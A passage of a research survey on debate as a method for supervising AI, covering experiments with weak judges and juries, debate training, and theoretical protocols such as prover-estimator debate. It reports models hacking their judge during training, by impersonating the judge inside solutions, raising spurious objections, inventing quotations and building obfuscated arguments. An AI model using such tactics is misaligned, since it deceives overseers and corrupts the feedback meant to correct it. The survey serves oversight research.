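which is 1 when all evidence is public and 0.5 when half of it is. The formula also gives 0.16 for ρ = 0.3 and 0.84 for ρ = 0.7, yet the forecasts were about equally good at all three of these lower settings. Li, Tao and colleagues think this is because cited documents soon reach the whole panel, so that what matters is that somebody first reads each one independently.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested the opposite arrangement, in which every agent read the same documents. Three copies of GPT-5.5, playing a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, judged whether the documents supported a claim. After two rounds, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single agent's to 8.5 points above it, depending on the dataset. The single agent was GPT-5 mini, not GPT-5.5, so these figures do not isolate the effect of debate. On the dataset with the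 largest gain, the panel scored 1.3 points below a single reasoning model.

In the panel's transcripts, second-round arguments mostly repeated those of the first round, and much of the change in accuracy came from the panel becoming more or less willing to call a claim supported. The agents' confidence was little help in finding errors. They were right about 58% of the time when they reported at least 90% confidence, and 63% of the time when they reported 60% to 70%. Ji also rewrote the three roles in several ways, but the answers to 49 of 120 test questions stayed wrong under every version.

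Different models can supply some of the missing variety even when they read the same documents, because they have learned different things. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for mistakes in other models' work. A pair that always settled on the right verdict when either member had it would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member. This is an upper limit, because the pair still has to work out which member to believe. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one is always right, so the figure reflects only how often one model could correct the other.

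## Debaters who argue before a weaker judge

Judged debate is meant for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, so researchers test it with a judge who is less capable than the debaters or lacks information they have.

### The standard experiment

The experimenter takes a question with one right and one wrong answer and assigns an answer to each debater. The debaters write opening speeches without seeing each other's, then argue for several rounds, and the judge picks an answer. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

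The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and nobody argues for the other side.

This baseline can be easy to beat. If a judge believes the consultant 90% of the time, whichever answer the consultant defends, the judge is right only 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the AI judge in one earlier study trusted the consultant about that often. Debate could beat consultancy there simply because one debater always argues for the right answer. Stricter tests compare debate with the judge's unaided answer, or with "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer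 it would give anyway.

### Stories that the judge cannot read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns about a story and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, alternated between debating and judging. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, and the judge could not. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so a debater could not invent one.

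After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the right answer and t is the number of times the judge continued. This rule rewards honest probabilities and penalises long debates. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1.

Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. The debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4. Human debate was the only condition with an average score (−0.89) better than the −1 for a coin flip. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and judges of human debates who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

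When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted little evidence and was bad at defending falsehoods. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

Michael's team also looked for the causes of wrong decisions. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong decision, the debater with the right answer had failed to use an important piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. In consultancy, the most common problem, found in 52% of errors, was that the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The researchers expect better debaters to reduce the first kind of error and better consultants to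 make the last kind worse. But better debaters would also defend wrong answers more skilfully. The comparison of debate with consultancy is also weaker because the team added consultancy partway through the study, when the mix of participants had changed.

### When persuasive debaters help the judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stories from the same collection with language models as debaters. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had the model draft up to 16 versions of a speech and kept the one that a judge model rated most convincing, a method called best-of-N sampling. Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and more accurate than model judges in every protocol. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

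That last result is surprising, because a persuasive debater is also better at defending the wrong answer. What matters is which side gains more. Suppose a debater has a rating R_T when it defends the true answer and R_F when it defends the false one, on the Elo scale used in chess. When it debates a copy of itself, the true side wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_T − R_F)/400)).

If practice raises both ratings by 200 points, the judge's accuracy doesn't change. If the ratings start out equal and practice adds 200 points to R_T but 100 to R_F, accuracy rises from 50% to 64%. If the false side gains the extra 100 points instead, accuracy falls to 36%. Khan's most persuasive debaters were comparatively better at arguing for correct answers, which matches the case where accuracy rises.

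This may be because the debates were about stories. A skilled debater with the right answer can find the passage that proves it and show the judge a verified quotation, whereas no passage proves the wrong answer. When nobody can quote decisive evidence, or the judge cannot tell whether a step in an argument is valid, skill may help both sides equally or help the false side more.

### Questions with nothing hidden

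Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate without hidden texts in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using questions on general knowledge, logic, science and school mathematics. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, which reports a similar replication, summarises their results. Debate slightly outperformed consultancy, but it beat unaided answers for only one of four judges. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. The replication also found signs that model judges favour debaters similar to themselves.

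A judge that sees the whole question may already be able to answer it, and the debaters have no hidden text to reveal, so they can help only by improving the judge's reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when this happens. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. Neither had to defend an answer it would not have given. The judge then labeled the solution right or wrong. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

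The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For the label "right", F1 is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of right solutions the judge approved, b is the number of wrong solutions it approved, and c is the number of right solutions it rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for "wrong". If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%, because it never catches an error.

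The table shows how much debate changed macro-F1 compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Task | Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
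| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on code, so the extra computation does not explain the gain.

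In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after reading the critic's argument, often just summarising it. This explanation fits the data, but with only five pairs, it needs testing on new ones. In a later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky's team says instead that the judge has to be above some threshold of capability. That threshold cannot be the ability to solve the task alone, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and still benefited.

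In the successful pairs, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, so debate mainly passed the critic's verdict on to the judge. Rebuttals added nothing, and the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when it saw only the critic's first statement. One online commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* called the format a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, which is a fair criticism because nothing rewarded the critic for misleading the judge. A user who trusted the critic could take its verdict directly, but supervision is hard because that trust may be misplaced.

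### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct a judge who already holds a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. In one debate, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it dropped research into them as unviable. Participants chose a claim, read a debate with three short speeches per side, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft.

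Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People also started below 50%, so some of the rise would have happened even if they had changed their answers at random. The consultancy group started at 51%, so random changes would not have raised its accuracy. Among people who read a debate in this experiment or a related one, 61% chose correctly, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident afterwards.

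The table gives percentage accuracy before and after debate for models that judged without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a skilful argument for the false claim could hurt more than an argument for the true one could help. Carro's team suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would also explain why it works well when the story is hidden from the judge.

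The researchers then instructed the models to hold true or false general beliefs. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 answer in line with its assigned belief more often. Claude's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Some of this may be an effect of the prompt, which told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons.

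### Training a model to debate

The debaters in the experiments so far were people or ready-made models. Ansh Radhakrishnan tried training debaters in 2023, but this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model by having it debate itself about stories hidden from the judge. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4 points, a gain that did not appear when they trained consultants instead.

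Training debaters, unlike running a single debate, can teach them to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen because the debaters keep improving while the judge stays the same, and the reward goes to whatever convinces the judge. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics before a weaker judge. Its solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

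In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

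The same model played two roles, a solver that wrote a solution and a critic that argued against it. The judge read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Each role's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. A third version replaced the judge with an answer key, to show how well the model could learn from perfect feedback. The researchers also used the key to measure progress in the debate and baseline versions, but not to train them.

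They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN count right solutions the judge accepted and wrong ones it rejected, and FP and FN count wrong solutions it accepted and right ones it rejected. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

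The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge. Its solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, along with authoritative language and claims that the problem was flawed. By 30% of the way through training, the impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions, and by 60% it appeared in almost all of them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's reliability fell.

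With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of collapsing. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the answer key, or the 45% the paper reports. Kenton's team considers the stability more important than the 2.1-point gain. Without an answer key, nobody can see when accuracy peaks and stop training there.

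Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so exploitation had less chance to develop in the same number of steps. Slower learning is probably not the whole explanation, because the solver still showed none of the baseline's impersonation late in training.

The critic also needed constraints. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they also left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that players in debate training will exploit the judge by default unless some rule restrains them. Instructing the critic to be honest was not enough. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to quibble over wording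 instead, because its reward was higher when the solver lost.

In another test, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The baseline exploited this judge even faster. A critic helped less than before because it learned to invent quotations, which the judge often accepted. When the solver could answer the critic, accuracy rose nearly to the level reached with the standard judge and a single critique. With the standard judge, this extra round had made no difference, much as in Elasky's tests. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, also found that more rounds made judges harder to exploit.

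Gould's team found no measurable benefit from optimising the critic as well as the solver, whereas in early DeepMind runs a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The results may differ because Gould's method applies less optimisation pressure. It only selects among speeches that a model already writes, while long training can produce tactics that a fixed critic never learns to answer.

The DeepMind researchers also tested the critic's ability to recognize correct solutions separately from its ability to convince the judge. The critic became good at labeling solutions right or wrong when trained with the answer key, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

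### Juries

A debater can win with a falsehood even before a good judge if the judge's errors are predictable. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and they suggest diverse juries as a remedy.

Suppose a judge falls for one misleading argument in ten, and a debater can try ten unrelated misleading arguments in training. The debater has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that works. If three judges with unrelated weaknesses vote, a given argument fools a majority only 2.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the ten works falls to 25%. If the three judges have the same weaknesses, they are as easy to fool as one.

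The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues included juries. A vote among human judges was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not raise accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Among model judges, neither voting nor larger panels raised accuracy significantly.

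In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges tended to follow the majority. In panels of three, minority judges who were right gave up their answer in 25.8% of cases, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Correct judges switched more often even though they had started out more confident. This is only weak evidence against the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, because the difference was not statistically significant in a test on the three-judge panels that took confidence into account, and the false beliefs came from prompts that some judges may have followed more rigidly.

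In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. With seven judges, correct minorities abandoned their answer in 11.1% of cases, and wrong minorities corrected themselves in 27.8%. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but slightly lowered the accuracy of uniform panels. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only cause. Because the debaters defended fixed claims and weren't trained against these juries, the experiment cannot show how well a jury would resist debaters that search for its weaknesses.

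### Advisers that may change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced competition between debaters with collaboration. Two strong models that disagreed on an expert-level question tried to find the exact source of their disagreement, and each could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker judge model then gave the final answer. Averaged over two pairs of strong models, three benchmarks and two judges, this method was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for debate with fixed sides.

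On each test question, exactly one of the two advisers had started out right, so a judge who flipped a coin between their answers would have scored 50%. Debate did no better. Showing the judge both advisers' independent arguments gave 57.0%, and always taking the stronger adviser's first answer would have given 64.6%. The collaborative method beat debate but did not beat the stronger adviser's first answers.

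The judge also had little left to decide, because the advisers ended in agreement on about 98% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The method is close to peer debate with a formal approval at the end, and it shares the risk that the agents will agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang's team calls an "agreement trap". The final answer was right only 62% of the time, so the advisers must have agreed on a wrong answer on more than a third of the questions. The method also assumes that both advisers are honest. In tests with stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

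### A debater that believes a falsehood

Most of these experiments make a debater dishonest by assigning it the wrong answer, whereas a confident hallucinator would have given that answer anyway. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked four models 300 moral and controversial questions, kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded, and treated these stable answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated both sides of each question with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

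All four models won more often when they defended their own view. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is a handicap. But they point out that a debater convinced of a wrong answer could argue as well as its opponent, which would undermine the premise of debate.

Suppose that believing its own side gives a debater a 100-point Elo advantage, and that the debaters are otherwise equal. By the Elo formula, a debater that believes the truth then beats one that knows it is defending a falsehood 64% of the time. If each debater believes its own side, the judge picks the true answer half the time. If both are copies of one model with the same misconception, the debater assigned the true answer argues against its belief, and the true answer wins only 36% of the time.

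The real effect of belief may be smaller. Haiku chose the same side in 78% to 86% of repeated trials of a question, whichever debater argued for it, so its own opinions strongly influenced its decisions. If it shared the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often when defending those opinions without arguing any better. When GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those that went against the model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no correct answers, so the study could not measure how often debaters mislead a judge by arguing for wrong answers they sincerely believe.

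In the debates about hidden stories, a debater that was convinced of its reading could still lose if its opponent found a quotation that contradicted it. Elasky's critics could likewise object to a proposer's honest mistake. But when those critics were wrong, they had usually approved a faulty solution, so an error that both models missed could reach the judge unchallenged.

Training may also work better against deception than against hallucination. In one of the DeepMind experiments, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver could work out the right answer, and it learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A solver that has only a false answer can improve only if training teaches it something new, and the judge will keep rewarding that answer until a critic exposes it as false.

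## Debate games with a proof that honesty wins

Experiments with judges show how debate works for particular models and tasks. Theorists have defined debate as a game with exact rules and proved what happens when both sides play well. These proofs also cover questions too large for anyone to check, where an experimenter could not tell which debater was right.

Irving and colleagues began this work in 2018 with a zero-sum game in which two debaters, here called Alice and Bob, defend competing answers before a judge. The judge follows an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing." They hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, both debaters should do best by telling the truth.

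Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after each statement, so the debate should end only when one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

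The possible arguments and replies form a huge tree, and a debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare a debate to a game of Go, the board game. A novice cannot tell whether a move is good, but can count the score after two strong players have finished the game. One game is evidence about the first move only because both players chose their later moves well.

"AI Safety via Debate" also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal, and they could pick misleading ones but could not fake them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

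### What a limited judge can decide

For their main theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes by the resources needed to answer them, and longer debates let the same judge decide larger classes. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

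| Statements | The answer is yes if | Class | Questions in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | The judge can answer them alone in polynomial time |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | For every "yes", some statement survives all possible replies |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | A computer can answer them with polynomial memory, however long it takes |

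The proof relies on the textbook result that every PSPACE question can be written as a formula like the one in the last row. Alice, who argues for "yes", chooses the statements marked ∃, and Bob chooses those marked ∀. Alice can win whatever Bob says if the answer is yes, and Bob can win whatever Alice says if it is no, so the debater on the correct side wins with optimal play.

PSPACE includes some very hard problems, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. It also includes simulations that run for exponentially many steps, as long as a description of the current state stays short.

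### A dispute over a million numbers

Suppose Alice says that a list of a million numbers, each between 0 and 99, adds up to 50,312,417. The true total is 50,312,407, and Bob objects. Alice now has to give a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to her original one. Since her original total is 10 too high, at least one of the new totals must also be wrong. Suppose she gives 25,140,233 for the first half, which is correct, and 25,172,184 for the second, which is 10 too high.

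Bob challenges the second half. Alice splits it in two and gives a total for each part, and Bob again challenges a part with a wrong total. They repeat this, halving the disputed part of the list every round. Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, only one number is left after 20 rounds. Alice has by then claimed that this number is, for example, 47. The judge looks it up, finds 37 and declares Bob the winner.

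The judge has done 20 additions and looked up one number, whereas adding up the whole list would have taken 999,999 additions. If Alice's total had been correct, she could have given true figures in every round and won, whichever part Bob challenged. Her best strategy is therefore to state the true total at the start.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round, so the method works even for lists too long for any computer to go through.

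### Optimal play and training

The theorem guarantees that the debater with the right answer has a winning strategy, but actual debaters may not find it. Suppose Bob knows that Alice's total is wrong, but he adds up the first half incorrectly and challenges that half. Alice's figure there is correct, so she defends it successfully and her false total stands. If Alice and Bob make the same mistake about the total, Bob never objects. A perfect opponent would beat an honestly mistaken debater, but the theorem does not guarantee that the opponent will be perfect.

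The verdict also depends entirely on the last step. If the judge misreads 37 as 47, Alice wins, even though Bob made no mistake in any of the 20 rounds.

Training would have to lead the debaters to optimal or nearly optimal play. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem separately. In its model, the debaters face a series of questions and learn only the judge's verdict after each debate. They know which rules the judge might be using, but not which one the judge actually uses. For some sets of rules, debaters who oppose each other cannot learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate in choosing informative arguments learn after a fixed number of mistakes, where a mistake is a wrong opening answer.

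Lechner and colleagues also prove that a few wrong verdicts can greatly increase a learner's mistakes. In some cases, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes a number proportional to d × k when the judge errs k times. In ordinary learning from corrected answers, k wrong corrections add only about k mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. These are worst cases built for a proof, so they don't show that debate training usually fails. But in practice, trained critics have learned to win with spurious objections, so the gap between optimal play and what training produces is a concern.

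In the same paper, Lechner and colleagues question whether PSPACE is the right measure of success. An AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in that class, however capable it becomes. They think its advantage over people will come mostly from what it has learned about the world, which the 2018 theorem leaves out.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the dispute over the sum, Bob can find the wrong half by adding up the numbers himself. In other disputes, finding the error would take more computation than any real debater has. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this happened when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often produce an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a flaw that neither side could feasibly locate.

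Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked whether a 617-digit number is prime. Both can run a quick test that shows it is not. But the number is the product of two large random primes, and no published method can find them in a feasible time. Alice still claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten statements is false, but not which one. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten more, and he has to guess again. To expose her, he would have to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

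Barnes and Christiano use a similar example but consider it too easy to spot, because a judge might see that nobody could have checked all those factors. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, a debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were correct, and is about 50% likely to be true otherwise. The debater uses this claim to support the wrong answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument is likely to contain false claims, but the debater may not know which ones.

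Honest arguments can look just as complicated. In two honest arguments from the physics debates, the debaters had made about 30 claims and worked out less than half of the argument. The debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most 4 percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small physical claim to decide correctly.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and one debater says that it is sound while the other says that it has a flaw. Even if one step is flawed, a randomly chosen step will be correct 99% of the time, so the judge can hardly tell a flawed argument from a sound one without checking most of the steps. Barnes and Christiano conclude that limiting debaters to polynomial time reduces what the judge can decide from PSPACE to MA, a much more modest class. For questions in MA, a debater can write out a complete proof of a "yes", which the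 judge can check using random choices.

A model can produce an obfuscated argument without intending to deceive. If it believes a wrong answer, it can write a long justification with a flaw that it cannot see and that an opponent with the same abilities may also miss.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making Alice write out her argument in full. In the dispute over the sum, she would write the running total after each of the million numbers. Bob then checks each line and points to one where the new total doesn't follow from the previous one. The judge checks only that line. If the final total is wrong, at least one line must be wrong, and Bob can find it with about as much work as Alice needed to write the list.

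The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. Extra power does not help Alice hide a flaw, because every line has to be simple enough to check. In the example with the 617-digit number, she would have to write a line for every factor she ruled out instead of dismissing a whole range in one sentence, and there are far too many factors to list.

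Some steps in an argument may depend on human judgement, such as whether a model's interpretation of a contract clause is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. During training, the debaters would predict people's judgements on most steps, and people would judge only the disputed one.

People do not always give the same judgement, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities:

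1. At each step, Alice reports the probability of the next result.
2. A random number that both debaters help to generate then determines the result.
3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. The judge then collects many judgements of the disputed step and compares their average with her figure.

The proof assumes that small errors in these probabilities have only a limited effect on the final answer. The researchers also checked the main theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

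The fixed number of judgements can be very large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives it as 192d² ln 100, where d is 150 times a measure of how sensitive the computation is to errors. If that measure is 1, the judge must make about 20 million judgements of a single step. Proofs like this often use larger constants than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer.

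Requiring a full argument also rules out many questions, because an expert may be sure of an answer from experience but unable to write out every step in terms a layperson could check.

A second debater may not always be necessary. In some protocols, a single system proves its answer to a judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends these protocols to computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgement.

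### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, keeps the short path of the original game but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which corrects an error in the original theorem. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debate works as follows:

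1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These may imply a different probability for the original question from the one Bob gave before. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she named the wrong direction.
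5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false, which is enough to reject the main claim, and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to choose a subclaim for which his figure is wrong. She will probably choose a true one, where he is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so hiding the flaw earns her almost nothing.

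Bob needs protection against this strategy, but Alice also needs protection against a Bob who doubts everything. For this, the proof assumes that her argument is stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with a probability of at most

ρ × ε,

where ρ is a fixed number that measures the argument's sensitivity.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. Small doubts about each study therefore have a limited effect, and ρ is 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps is much more sensitive to small doubts. If exactly one unknown step is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 100.

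Without stability, an honest Alice can lose. Suppose all 100 steps of her proof are correct, but Bob says one of them is wrong and gives each a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.01 on each step, so Alice gains very little by exposing him. An honest Bob would give the same answers about a proof with one hidden flaw. The protocol cannot distinguish these cases and rejects both arguments. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful, but does not make it accept false claims.

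Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require debaters to give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical claims, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It is not known how many important questions have a stable argument.

The theorem also gives little help in finding a good Bob. It proves that one exists, but his computation can exceed Alice's by a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof constructs him by repeatedly comparing his probabilities with the correct answers, which nobody could do for questions this hard. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, so she may still win on some.

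### Challenging a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of questions. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which ones are true. If her argument is too sensitive to small errors, Bob can show this and she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. The debate continues with that subclaim until the judge can decide a single small question.

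Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion, when at most 49 do. At least 17 of her 66 statements are then false, so Bob has about a 26% chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false statement could have changed the majority, and Bob might have had a 2% chance of finding it. The limit on sensitivity rules out arguments like the second one.

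In general, if Alice's answer is wrong, each round leads to another wrong statement with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, the chance of catching her is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, it is at least 1 in 64, and 300 repetitions catch her at least once with probability 99%. Checking every final claim would take 970,299 (99³) judgements. If Alice is right about the question and all the subclaims, she wins every repetition, so a single defeat shows that she was wrong about something.

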